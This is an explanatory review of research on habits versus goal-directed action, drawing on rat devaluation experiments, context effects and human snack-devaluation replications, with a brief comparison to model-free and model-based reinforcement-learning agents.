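# Context-bound habits versus unified goals in people and trained agents

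## Two questions about motivation, and the tests that address them

Psychologists explain a practised action in two main ways. Suppose a person at a desk reaches into a bowl and eats a crisp. The person may want a crisp and know that reaching will bring one. Or they may have reached into that bowl so often that the sight of it now triggers the movement, whether or not they want a crisp. Psychologists call the reach a goal-directed action if it depends both on the person knowing which outcome it brings and on how much they value that outcome now. They call it a habit if a cue or setting from earlier practice triggers it, regardless of how much the person now values the outcome.

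An onlooker cannot tell which explanation is right, because the reaching looks the same either way. Experimenters therefore change something, such as the taste of the crisps, and watch whether the reaching changes too. They developed these methods with rats pressing levers for food and later adapted them for people. The same distinction now comes up in arguments about artificial agents that learn from reward. Those arguments often conflate two questions, though answering one does not answer the other. The first, outcome control, is whether a given action depends on the current value of its outcome. The second, unity, is whether all of an agent's actions serve one set of goals across situations.

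### The belief criterion and the desire criterion

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, restate their 1990 argument about when a scientist may explain an animal's action by what the animal thinks and wants. They ask for experimental evidence that a belief that the action brings some outcome and a desire for that outcome jointly produce the action. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, give the same two criteria without the mental vocabulary. A goal-directed action reflects knowledge of the relation between the action and its consequences, and its outcome is desirable at the moment of choice.

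Contingency degradation, which means breaking the link between an action and its outcome, tests for the belief. A rat first learns that pressing a lever brings a food pellet. The experimenter then starts to deliver the same pellets whether or not the rat presses. Rats in such experiments press less, and *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* takes this as a sign that they had learned, and kept updating, what pressing does. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the standard measure of the link, written ΔP:

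ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose reaching into the bowl yields a crisp nine times in ten and sitting still never does, so ΔP is 0.9. If a colleague starts handing crisps round so freely that sitting still also yields one nine times in ten, ΔP drops to zero, although the crisps taste as good as before and reaching still works. Someone who acts on a belief about what reaching achieves now has no reason to reach.

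Outcome devaluation changes the value of the outcome without changing the link between the action and the outcome. The experimenter lets the rat eat its fill of the pellets, or pairs them with an injection that makes it ill, and then gives it access to the lever again. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that the change in value can directly affect pressing only if the rat knows that pressing brings pellets and can judge pellets by its present needs. A rat that presses less has therefore met both criteria, but one that keeps pressing may have failed either.

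Experimenters run the test in extinction, meaning the lever delivers nothing. If pellets still arrived, the rat could taste one, find it disgusting, and learn to press less without any foresight. Many experiments also train two actions for two rewards, such as a lever for pellets and a chain for sugar water, and devalue only one reward. A rat that felt full or unwell might do less of both, but to cut back only on the action whose reward was devalued, it must know which action brings which reward.

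An outcome's worth can also rise. In an experiment that Dolan and Dayan describe, thirsty rats learned to press a lever, some for water and others for a salt solution. The experimenters later deprived the rats of salt and tested them in extinction. The rats that had earned the salt solution pressed more eagerly than the others. They had evidently learned that pressing brought something salty, even though they had no use for salt during training.

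A change in behaviour is fairly strong evidence of goal-directed action. The absence of a change is harder to interpret, because the experimenter may have altered the wrong thing. Heyes and Dickinson give an example from Dickinson's own laboratory. When rats are made thirsty instead of hungry, they adjust how hard they work for sugar water if they have earlier had the chance to consume both sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. Rats without that experience have not yet learned what sugar water is worth to a thirsty animal, so a steady rate of pressing does not show that no desire lies behind it. In people, the devaluation itself can be incomplete. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, point out that participants who have eaten a snack to fullness may go on working for it in order to eat it later, which is still goal-directed. When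 they reanalysed data from two earlier experiments, they found that apparent habits depended on how well the devaluation had worked.

Researchers thus usually infer a habit when an agent fails a test for goal-directed action. In *Stimulus control of habits*, Turner and Balleine (2023) observe that the field has two such tests but no established positive test for habit, and they try to build one. They trained rats to make a different response to each of two signals, with both responses earning the same food. After the food was devalued, the rats kept responding and matched each response to its signal. The shared reward cannot explain this matching, so it is direct evidence that the signals controlled the responses.

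### Why so many tests measure a response withheld

Devaluation removes the reason for an action without giving a reason to do something else. A goal-directed agent would then do nothing, so tests often measure whether the agent holds back. Psychologists call it response inhibition when someone withholds or cancels a prepared or practised response, as when the person at the desk starts to reach out, then pulls their hand back.

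One task from de Wit and colleagues shows how the measure works. Volunteers wore electrodes on both wrists. A white shape on the left of a screen warned of an unpleasant shock to the left wrist, which they could prevent by pressing a left foot pedal within 750 milliseconds. The right side worked the same way. After training, the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the volunteers they had done so. A fully goal-directed volunteer should ignore the warning for that wrist and keep responding to the other. The continued responses are as important as the withheld ones because they show that the volunteer hasn't simply stopped taking part.

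A volunteer who still presses the pedal for the disconnected wrist may have a strong habit, but De Wit and colleagues stress that weak goal-directed control would produce the same error. Most tasks of this kind cannot separate the two. People may also differ in their ability to stop. Two people may feel an equal pull towards the pedal and be equally clear that pressing is pointless, yet one may be better at holding the foot still. Not pressing therefore doesn't prove that no habit has formed. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave habitual responses when they had to answer very fast but responded in line with their goals when they had longer to prepare.

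Withholding an action can also bear on the belief criterion. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* notes that an agent should withhold actions that prevent the outcome it wants. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that could not do this consistently. The pigeon had started pecking at a small visual signal that always came before food. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever it pecked. With no food following the signal, the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, and the pecking returned. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food while holding back should have corrected the belief. Instead, getting food restored the pecking each time, which suggests that the pigeon was responding to what the signal predicted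 rather than to what its pecks achieved.

### Outcome control and unity

Each of these tests examines one or two actions to see whether they depend on the outcomes they produce. Unity concerns how an agent's many actions fit together. Dependence on outcomes and unity can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | One set of goals across situations | Different priorities in different situations |
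|---|---|---|
| The action depends on its outcome's current worth | Someone saving for a house cooks at home, turns down trips and works extra shifts, and drops the shifts when they no longer pay | A shop manager counts every penny at work and drops any product that stops selling, but at Friday's card game pays any price for excitement and leaves when the game turns dull |
| The action does not depend on its outcome's current worth | A cautious driver buckles up even to sit in a parked car, one of many routines that a steady concern for safety put in place | An office worker lights a cigarette on the balcony without wanting it and on Saturdays sets off on a practised run without wanting that either, and the two routines serve nothing in common |

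*Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood et al., 2021) uses the seatbelt example to distinguish a habit that agrees with a goal from an action that the goal drives. Wearing the belt serves safety, but the driver need not think of safety, even unconsciously, each time they buckle it. The driver's routines are more loosely unified than those of someone saving for a house. Their unity comes from how the driver acquired them and from the driver's readiness to correct them when they go wrong.

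The shop manager's combination is the easiest to overlook, because purposeful behaviour in each place looks like evidence of a single purpose behind it all. In *Making sense of animals*, the philosopher Susan Hurley allows for something similar in other species, arguing that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality". An animal on such an island has a real reason for what it does, and can be mistaken about it, but the reason is tied to a particular context, perhaps a social one, and the animal cannot freely transfer it to others.

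Devaluing one outcome in one setting shows which row of the table an action belongs to, but not which column. If a rat stops pressing a lever once it dislikes the pellets, it was pressing to get them. The result doesn't show how the rat weighs food against safety, or whether it would weigh them the same way in another cage. To learn that, the experimenter would have to offer the same choices in several settings and compare the trade-offs the rat makes. Different behaviour in different settings would not be enough to show divided goals, since a person with one settled set of priorities can whisper in a library and shout at a football match.

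Whether a response is a habit or a goal-directed action may depend on the setting. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews an experiment in which rats practised a lever press briefly in one chamber and then for much longer in a second, which had different smells, sights and surfaces. The experimenters next gave the rats an aversion to the food pellets in both chambers and tested them in extinction, with no pellets delivered. The rats pressed less in the first chamber, but the aversion made no difference to their pressing in the second. A researcher who tested only one chamber would have called the response goal-directed if it was the first and a habit if it was the second. As a human parallel, Bouton describes a driver who set out for the grocery store one Sunday and was well on the way to the laboratory before noticing.

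In the chamber experiment, the pellets had lost their value to the rats in both chambers, but whether that loss affected their pressing depended on the chamber. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the rats had different goals in the two places.

A setting can affect how an animal responds even if the animal has never practised the response there. In *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats*, 28 rats ate junk food in one setting and ordinary chow in another, then learned to press two levers for two new foods in a third. After devaluation, the experimenters tested them in all three settings. The junk-food setting made the rats' responses more habitual. Since the rats had not learned to press the levers there, weakened goal-directed control is a more likely cause than a habit triggered by the setting.

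### Policies, models and training without a model

Computer scientists study the same problem in reinforcement learning, the theory of how a system can learn from reward which actions to choose. Their terms overlap with the psychological ones but do not match them exactly. A policy is an agent's mapping from situations to actions, and "when the bowl is in view, reach" is a small part of one. Two agents may follow the same policy but arrive at it through quite different calculations.

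In model-based control, the agent chooses actions by working out their consequences from a model of the environment. Dolan and Dayan picture this as a branching tree. The agent starts from its current situation, follows each available action to the situations it might lead to, repeats this from each of those, and adds up the value of the outcomes along each branch. If the agent learns that the crisps have gone stale, the branch that ends in crisps immediately loses its value and the agent stops reaching for them. The drawback is that the tree grows with every further step, so the computation soon exceeds what attention and working memory can handle.

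A model-free learner learns from reward which actions to take, without being given or explicitly building a model of what they lead to. In the simplest version, the agent caches a value for each action, an estimate of how much reward the action leads to, and revises it only after taking the action again. News that the crisps are stale does not change this value. The agent keeps reaching for them until it has had some bad ones, so in an extinction test, where no crisps are available, the devaluation has no immediate effect on its behaviour.

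Acting on cached values resembles a habit, and many researchers treat the two as the same. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021) point out in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* that a cached value still records how rewarding an action has been, whereas a habit in the classic sense is an association between a cue and a response, with no estimate of value.

The term "model-free" also causes confusion when applied to artificial agents. Neuroscientists often use it for a way of controlling behaviour, but for a trained network it describes the training method. An algorithm adjusted the network according to the reward its actions earned and never required it to predict what those actions would lead to. The network may still learn to anticipate consequences if doing so helps it earn reward. Conversely, Dolan and Dayan describe a technique called Dyna, in which an agent uses a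 model to rehearse experience and trains its cached values on the rehearsals, but does no planning when it later acts on those values. To find out how a trained agent will respond when an outcome loses its worth, researchers therefore have to test the agent or examine its internal workings.

### Who holds what

On one view, motivation is mostly context-bound, meaning that it is expressed where it was learned and is weak or absent elsewhere. Early behaviourists such as Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner held the purest form of this view, treating action as the product of the environment. Shard theory, a recent account of reward-trained agents, is a milder version. It describes these agents as collections of learned influences, each active only in some contexts.

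On the opposing side, Kruglanski and Szumowska maintain that "all human actions are driven by specific goals", a claim that Wood et al. quote and dispute. According to Melnikoff and colleagues, Bernhard Hommel thinks that a broad goal of acting quickly and easily is enough to explain why people favour well-practised actions. In *Associations do not energize behavior* (2021), Eder and Dignath defend the psychologist Kurt Lewin's century-old argument that a link between a stimulus and a response cannot by itself motivate anyone to act.

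Wood et al. object that no experiment could refute the claim that every action has a goal. Their example is a professor who walks to an office entrance despite knowing it is closed for renovation. Defenders of the claim can say that a leftover goal of using the old door won out, and if an experiment ruled out that goal, they could propose another. Even if the claim were true, it would not settle whether a person's goals are unified, because someone might have a goal behind every action and still pursue one set of goals on campus and another at home.

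Most habit researchers hold a mixed view. Wood et al. treat habits and goals as separate systems that interact. In their view, a setting brings a response to mind, and a sufficiently motivated person can override it. Balleine and Dezfouli argue in *Hierarchical Action Control* that the two systems collaborate more than they compete. On their account, a goal may select a whole routine, such as making tea, and each step then automatically triggers the next. Bouton thinks an animal keeps both kinds of learning after long practice, and that the habit suppresses the goal-directed action only in the setting where the habit formed.

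## Rats that keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found that spoiling a food after training affected rats' lever pressing even before they tasted the food again. Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which dates from around 1900, cannot fully explain this result. Under that law, each pellet a hungry rat earns strengthens a link between the chamber and the press, and the link then produces the pressing by itself, so spoiling the food should make no difference until the rat next tastes some.

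Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other. The researchers then gave the experimental group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats next had the lever, in an extinction test, the experimental group pressed less than the control group in both experiments.

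The control rats had also acquired an aversion, so illness alone cannot explain the difference between the groups. The rats received the two foods alternately within a session, so they got both in the same place and at about the same time, but only one food depended on pressing the lever. Adams and Dickinson also ran a reacquisition test, in which food was available again, to check that the two aversions were equally strong.

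The following year, Adams varied the amount of practice, as Steinfeld (2019) recounts in *Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference*. Rats that had earned about 100 pellets pressed less after the food was devalued, but rats that had earned about 500 pressed as much as rats that still liked the food. Overtraining had apparently turned a goal-directed action into a habit, and most later work on habits in animals starts from this result.

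Steinfeld's experiments in Mark Bouton's laboratory at the University of Vermont use a current version of the procedure. Rats kept at 80 percent of their initial body weight pressed a lever for 30 pellets a session, over three sessions for moderate training or twelve for overtraining. The researchers then removed the lever for the devaluation phase. "Paired" rats ate pellets and received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, in the same session. "Unpaired" rats received the same injections and about the same number of pellets, but on different days, so they had no reason to associate the pellets with nausea. After twelve to eighteen days, depending on the experiment, the paired rats were eating less than one pellet per session on average, and the extinction test could begin.

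Persistent pressing counts as a habit only if the rat no longer wants the food. Steinfeld therefore offered pellets again after the test, and the paired rats refused nearly all of them. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* reports that rats given amphetamine kept pressing for a devalued food during the extinction test, but that devaluation reduced visits to the food tray whatever drug the rats had received. Visits fell to 39 percent of the usual rate, compared with 109 percent in rats whose food had kept its value. The amphetamine-treated rats were therefore pressing the lever with little interest in collecting the food. Turner and Balleine found that rats with an aversion pressed as much as the others in extinction, but pressed less once pressing delivered pellets again.

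### How the food arrives

Whether rats keep pressing depends on the rule for delivering food as well as on the amount of practice. On a ratio schedule, a rat gets food after a certain number of presses. On an interval schedule, it gets food for the first press after a certain time has passed. Steinfeld describes a 1983 experiment in which Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams gave rats equivalent, moderate training on one schedule or the other. After the food was devalued, the rats on the ratio schedule pressed less, but those on the interval schedule did not.

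The two rules differ in how much a rat gains by working harder. Suppose a ratio schedule delivers a pellet for every tenth press on average. A rat that speeds up from 10 presses a minute to 20 doubles its income from one pellet a minute to two. On an interval schedule with random waits averaging half a minute, the rat has to wait for a pellet to become available and then press once more to collect it. If it presses *b* times a minute at irregular moments, then roughly

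pellets per minute = 1 / (0.5 + 1/*b*)

If the rat doubles its rate from 10 to 20 presses a minute, its yield now rises only from 1.67 pellets a minute to 1.82. Doubling the rate again adds less than a tenth of a pellet a minute.

In 1985 Dickinson also used this difference to explain the effect of practice. He proposed that a rat's pressing stays goal-directed while the rat experiences a correlation between how fast it presses and how much food it gets. Early in training, the rat presses faster from session to session and gets more food as it does. After long practice its rate settles, so even on a ratio schedule it sees little variation from which to learn that faster pressing brings more food. On this view, overtraining leads to habit by removing the experience of that correlation, and a schedule with a weak correlation can produce a habit much sooner. Perez and Dickinson, in *A theory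 of actions and habits*, later turned the idea into a model that adds together the response strengths from a goal-directed system and a habit system.

The account explains the contrast between ratio and interval schedules well, but Bouton observes that few experiments have tested whether the falling correlation creates the habit. His laboratory's results suggest that something else is involved. Thrailkill and colleagues trained rats to press a lever during a 30-second tone, when pellets were available, and not in the silence between tones. The rats pressed about 30 to 40 times a minute with the tone on and no more than 10 times a minute with it off. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, devaluation still reduced their pressing, although about 360 rewarded presses are enough to create a habit when the lever is available throughout a session.

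Dickinson could still be right at this point, because pressing and food rose and fell together with the tone. The researchers then noticed that the rats had earned food in only about half the tones. They compared rats that could earn at least one pellet in every tone with rats that could earn food in only half of them, keeping the total number of rewarded presses equal. Pressing became a habit in the rats that could earn food in every tone and stayed goal-directed in the others. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with six-second tones.

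Bouton's explanation is that animals pay less attention to a cue once they can predict what follows it, and may likewise pay less attention to their own behaviour once they can predict its result. A rat that is never surprised by the result of pressing would then stop attending to the press. This doesn't fit all of his own data. When the cue was the lever sliding into the chamber, habits developed whether or not food was reliable, perhaps because that cue is so conspicuous.

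*Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* cites several results that contradict the correlation account, including a study by DeRusso and colleagues of mice on two kinds of interval schedule. One kind had fixed waits and the other had varying waits, but both gave the same overall relation between pressing and food, so the correlation account predicts no difference. With extended training, the mice with varying waits became less sensitive to devaluation than the mice with fixed waits. Uncertainty about when food would come was therefore associated with habit, whereas in Bouton's laboratory uncertainty about whether it would come prevented habit. Both results may reflect attention, if animals that can learn the timing of food keep track of time as they work. *Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats* supports that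 interpretation, but nobody has a single rule that covers all these schedules.

### Damage that removes one kind of control

Brain damage can abolish goal-directed control in rats and spare habits, or do the reverse, which suggests that habits are not merely sluggish goal-directed actions. In 2003 Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau damaged one of two neighbouring areas in the frontal cortex of rats. Rats with prelimbic damage kept pressing for a devalued food even after only moderate training, while those with infralimbic damage still responded to devaluation after overtraining, when intact rats no longer did.

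Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and their colleagues found a similar division in the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain. Rats with damage to its dorsolateral (upper outer) part still pressed less for devalued food after training that made intact rats keep pressing. Damage to the dorsomedial (upper inner) part made rats ignore the devaluation even after training that normally leaves them goal-directed. General slowness or forgetfulness could not explain both results.

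In a 2013 study summarised by Steinfeld, Gremel and Costa trained mice to press a lever on a ratio schedule in one setting and on an interval schedule in another, then fed them to fullness on the food they had earned. Intact mice pressed less in the ratio setting but not in the interval setting. Mice with dorsomedial damage behaved habitually in both settings, and mice with dorsolateral damage were goal-directed in both. The mice with dorsolateral damage must have learned what pressing achieved even in the interval setting, so a schedule that encourages habit doesn't prevent an animal from learning this.

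Permanent brain damage can't show whether overtraining destroys a rat's knowledge of what the lever does or only overrides it, because early damage might stop the habit from forming at all. Coutureau and Killcross instead overtrained intact rats and then used a drug to temporarily inactivate the infralimbic cortex. The rats' pressing became sensitive to devaluation again, although nothing in the procedure had retaught them what the lever did, which suggests that overtraining had overridden this knowledge without destroying it.

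Later evidence calls into question the division between the prelimbic cortex for goal-directed actions and the infralimbic cortex for habits. Bouton describes an experiment by Shipman and colleagues in which silencing the infralimbic cortex reduced an extensively trained response and silencing the prelimbic cortex reduced a moderately trained one, as expected. But devaluation showed that both responses were goal-directed at the time. The infralimbic cortex may therefore matter for any well-practised response, whether or not it is a habit.

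### A change of setting

Bouton's laboratory found a way to weaken habits without manipulating the brain. In a 2015 experiment that Steinfeld describes, Thrailkill and Bouton gave rats either moderate or extensive training in one chamber. They devalued the food for half of each group, then tested all the rats in that chamber and in a second one that was familiar but had never been used for training. Every group pressed less in the second chamber. Among moderately trained rats, the difference in pressing between those that disliked the food and those that still liked it was the same in both chambers.

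That gap is a rough measure of how far pressing depends on the food's value, and it did not shrink in the new chamber. The pressing that remained after devaluation did decline there, and Thrailkill and Bouton attribute that pressing to habit. They concluded that a habit is present even after modest practice, and that the chamber is part of the cue that triggers it. The overtrained rats' pressing was insensitive to devaluation in both chambers, but weaker in the new one.

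Later experiments found that a new setting can make overtrained pressing goal-directed again. In one of them, the two-chamber experiment, rats practised briefly in one chamber and for much longer in another. The rats might have been goal-directed in the first chamber only because they had learned the action there, so Steinfeld repeated the training with 48 rats and tested half of them in a third chamber where they had never pressed. Devaluation reduced pressing there about as much as it did in the chamber of their early practice, so leaving the place where the habit had formed was enough to make pressing goal-directed again.

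The statistics are less decisive than this summary suggests. In the two-chamber experiment, with 15 rats in the analysis, devaluation had a reliable effect in the early-practice chamber but not in the overtraining chamber, and the difference between those two effects was not itself reliable (p = 0.25). In the larger experiment, devaluation had a clear effect outside the overtraining chamber and a borderline one inside it (p = 0.094), again with no reliable interaction between devaluation and chamber. The evidence for goal-directed control in the other chambers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it had disappeared in the overtraining chamber.

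In another experiment Steinfeld reports, eight rats with an aversion to the food and eight without had twelve training sessions in one chamber and were then tested in another, where the lever no longer delivered food. In the first test session, the rats with the aversion pressed less, as goal-directed rats would. By the next session they pressed as much as the others, though they were still in the second chamber. Steinfeld finds this pattern difficult to explain, but suggests that the habit may have recovered with time.

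Experiments in which the rats never changed chamber give better evidence that goal knowledge survives. Bouton and colleagues overtrained rats and then gave them an aversion to the pellets. In a control group, the aversion made no difference to pressing. Other rats received an unexpected half-hour meal of a different food in their home cage just before the test, and the aversion did reduce their pressing. Since the meal could not have taught them anything about the lever, they must have known throughout overtraining that pressing brought those particular pellets, and the surprise allowed them to use that knowledge. This counts against Perez and Dickinson's model, which, as Bouton points out, assumes that a habit erases the goal-directed learning it replaces.

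Bouton thinks a habit suppresses goal-directed action only in the context where it formed. He draws a parallel with extinction, in which a response fades when it stops earning food. An extinguished response often returns when the animal leaves the chamber where it faded, so the animal cannot have unlearned it. He defines context broadly, to include the time, a drug state, stress, and perhaps a surprising meal. This breadth makes the idea useful for thinking about addiction but harder to refute, because almost anything that restores goal-directed control could count as a change of context.

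A goal-directed action can also depend on the setting, but for a different reason. In a 2014 experiment by Trask and Bouton, pressing a lever brought grain and pulling a chain brought sugar in one chamber, and the reverse in another. After the experimenters paired one of the foods with illness in both chambers, the rats avoided the lever in one and the chain in the other. They were avoiding the same food in both chambers and knew which action produced it in each, although their movements alone might have suggested that they wanted different things in the two places.

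Bouton and his colleagues trained the aversion in every chamber they planned to use, so their experiments could not test whether a rat's dislikes carry over from one setting to another. The experiments therefore leave open whether the rat's goals are unified.

### Overtraining that leaves no habit

The finding that overtraining produces habits has been disputed almost from the start. Three years after Adams's report, Rescorla and Colwill (1985) published the opposite result in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many later studies also failed to produce habits by extensive training.

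Some of the clearest failures to produce habits come from ratio schedules. Garr and colleagues reported in 2021 that rats overtrained on these schedules remained goal-directed. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats worked for alcohol on a ratio schedule for at least 100 sessions and still pressed less after drinking their fill of it. With practice, some rats became less sensitive to this devaluation and others became more sensitive. Dickinson's account can accommodate these results if the rats' pressing rates kept varying enough to reveal the connection between pressing and reward. It has more difficulty explaining a 2020 study by Garr and colleagues, in which pressing on interval schedules stayed sensitive to devaluation when the waiting times were arranged in certain ways.

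One reply is that many of these experiments used a procedure that works against habit. Rats often learn two actions for two foods in the same chamber. Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* that the chamber then cues every available response, so it cannot trigger any one in particular. But training two actions does not always protect against habit. Bar Or and Klavir (2021) overtrained mice on two levers with two rewards in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, and the mice failed to adjust after one reward lost its value.

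A salient cue can also make a habit form quickly. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, each trial began when the lever slid into the chamber. Thirteen rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session and had become insensitive by the sixth. By contrast, the rats trained with a tone stayed goal-directed through 66 sessions, so there is probably no fixed amount of practice that turns an action into a habit.

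Bouton replies that some experiments may have created a habit and then accidentally switched it off. One example from his laboratory is the Shipman experiment, in which an extensively trained response unexpectedly proved goal-directed. Towards the end of training, the rats had also learned a new response in a second chamber. When Trask and colleagues removed those sessions, the original response became a habit. When they brought back the visits to the second chamber, but with free pellets and no new response to learn, the habit disappeared again. Bouton's explanation could therefore be tested in this case. He suggests that something similar may explain why de Wit and colleagues failed to produce habits in people by overtraining, but he has not identified what would have switched those habits off.

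## Stale popcorn and laboratory snacks: devaluing food in people

Researchers can test habits that people already have or train new ones in the laboratory. Neal, Wood and colleagues took the first approach in *The Pull of the Past* (2011), a pair of field experiments. They gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn and asked how often they ate popcorn at the cinema. People who rarely ate it there ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. People with a strong habit ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, and their hunger and how much they liked the popcorn made little difference.

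This persistence depended on the setting. As de Wit and colleagues summarise it, a strong self-reported habit predicted eating stale popcorn in the cinema but not in a meeting room. In the second experiment, Neal and colleagues had cinema-goers eat with either their usual hand or the other one. Habitual eaters using their usual hand again ate similar amounts of stale and fresh popcorn, but those using the other hand ate less of the stale popcorn, even though they were still in the cinema.

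People who eat a lot of popcorn evidently still preferred it fresh, because if they didn't mind stale popcorn, they should have eaten it in the meeting room too. In the cinema, that preference had little influence on how much they ate, so the difference between the two places is not a sign of divided goals.

In one respect this was a harder test than the extinction tests given to rats, because the cinema-goers could taste the stale popcorn with every mouthful. They still kept eating, whereas rats that keep pressing for a devalued food in extinction usually slow down once the lever delivers it again. The film may have distracted the cinema-goers from the taste.

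The experimenters chose who got stale popcorn, but they could not control who already had a habit of eating popcorn at the cinema. Habitual eaters may differ from other people in ways unrelated to repetition. Some may like chewing something during a film, and stale popcorn serves that goal nearly as well as fresh. A cinema is also darker and more absorbing than a meeting room, and eating with the non-dominant hand is slow enough that people have time to notice what they are eating. To show that repetition itself makes an action insensitive to its outcome, an experimenter has to assign some people more practice than others.

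### One day or three days of pressing for snacks

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) did this in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*. They recruited 32 volunteers who enjoyed chocolate and corn chips, and asked them to fast for at least six hours before each session. The volunteers lay in a brain scanner and looked at fractal images on a screen. One fractal meant a particular button could earn M&Ms, a second meant another button could earn Fritos, and a third meant rest.

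Volunteers could press as often as they liked. Most presses showed only a grey circle for a twentieth of a second, but a successful press showed a picture of the snack. Volunteers ate the snacks they had earned after the scan. Each second, a snack had a one-in-ten chance of becoming available, and the next press then earned it. The researchers chose this interval schedule because such schedules produce habits faster in animals.

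One group had two eight-minute sessions on a single day. The other had four a day for three days, for a total of 96 minutes of training instead of 16. The researchers then asked each volunteer to eat one of the two snacks until it was no longer pleasant. Back in the scanner, the volunteers saw the fractals again for three minutes, but could no longer win snacks. The researchers kept this test short because people eventually notice that no snacks are arriving.

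The 16 people in the one-day group cut back on pressing for the snack they had just filled up on, compared with the other snack. The 15 people in the three-day group, from which the researchers had excluded one outlier, showed no such difference. The effect of devaluation depended on the amount of training (F(1,29) = 7.9, p < 0.05). The two groups had pressed at similar rates at the end of training, and their ratings of the devalued snack had fallen by similar amounts, so neither pressing rates nor ratings explain the result.

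De Wit and colleagues put the size of this interaction at 0.78. If the true effect were that large, an experiment with only 16 people in total would have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. They also point out that small samples can exaggerate effects.

The scans gave the behavioural result some support. In the three-day group, the posterior putamen responded more strongly to cues as training went on. Tricomi and colleagues regard this region as part of the human counterpart of the dorsolateral striatum, which rats need to act habitually. The experiment seemed to have reproduced in people both the effect of overtraining and some of its biology.

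### The failures to repeat it

Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues ran five experiments with 304 people in all. In the first, volunteers pressed foot pedals to avoid shocks. In the last two, the researchers tried to repeat the snack experiment outside a scanner.

| People | Outcome, and how it lost its importance | Practice compared | Did more practice reduce sensitivity to devaluation? |
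|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Shock to a wrist; experimenters disconnected one electrode | 2 or 33 trials per signal | No (p = 0.19) |
| 72 | Loud noise in an ear; experimenters removed one earpiece | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Unclear (p = 0.062), with no steady increase |
| 43 | Pictures of coins worth points; some coins began to cost points | 32 and 160 trials per signal, in the same people | No (p = 0.21) |
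| 64 | M&Ms and corn chips; volunteers ate one to fullness | One day or three, about 1,900 or 8,600 presses | No (F < 1) |
| 51 | M&Ms and popcorn; volunteers ate one to fullness | One day or three, about 2,100 or 11,400 presses | No (F < 1) |

The noise experiment came closest to a positive result. People with 48 trials per signal seemed less sensitive to devaluation than people with four. But people with 96 trials, spread over two days, did not differ reliably from those with four. That is hard to explain if practice steadily builds a habit. In the shock experiment, the better-trained group tended to press more for both wrists, including the one still at risk, so their extra pressing looks more like better learning of the task than habit.

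In the two snack experiments, practice made almost no difference to people's sensitivity to devaluation. One measure of this sensitivity is the change in pressing for the snack that kept its value minus the change for the devalued one. In New York this difference was 0.66 presses per second after one day of training and 0.84 after three. In Amsterdam it was 1.41 after one day and 1.39 after three. In both cities the data were nearly four times as likely if training had no effect on sensitivity as if it had some.

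The Amsterdam volunteers who trained for three days also agreed more strongly that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to. Practice may thus have made the action feel more automatic without making it less dependent on its outcome. A person's report that an action "just happens" is therefore weak evidence that it is a habit in the sense the devaluation test measures.

De Wit and colleagues looked for differences that might explain why their results did not match the original, and found one in the instructions. In all three snack experiments, volunteers were told that they need not keep pressing if they wanted no more of a snack. De Wit's volunteers heard this at the start of every day, but the original volunteers heard it only on the first. The original one-day group therefore took the test on the day they heard it, and the three-day group took it two days later. Fading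 memory of the instruction, rather than habit, could have produced the original result, although de Wit and colleagues suspect that the detail is minor.

A more prominent explanation was the scanner, which is noisy, confined and perhaps stressful, and stress may favour habits. Four laboratories, in Pasadena, Hamburg, Sydney and Tel Aviv, then repeated the experiment together, with an analysis plan registered in advance. All three researchers from the original study took part. *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. The laboratories tested 327 people and analysed data from 306, divided into five samples. In every sample, people cut back more on pressing for the snack they had eaten to fullness than for the other snack, and the amount of training did not reliably change this in any sample.

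Pool and colleagues combined their data with data from the earlier snack experiments, for a total of 402 people. The standardised effect of devaluation was 0.54 after one day of training and 0.41 after three. The difference is in the direction that Tricomi and colleagues reported, but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). One of the Pasadena samples did the task lying still on a scanner bed while a speaker played recorded scanner noise.

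Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023) used a real scanner again for *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain*, and tested 123 people, about four times as many as in the original experiment. To make sure the volunteers ate their fill, they served the snack in a bowl holding about 1.4 litres, told people that the bowl's size was arbitrary and that they could ask for more, and checked that they were sure when they said they had finished. Training again made no significant difference to the effect of devaluation (F(1,121) = 0.33, p = 0.567).

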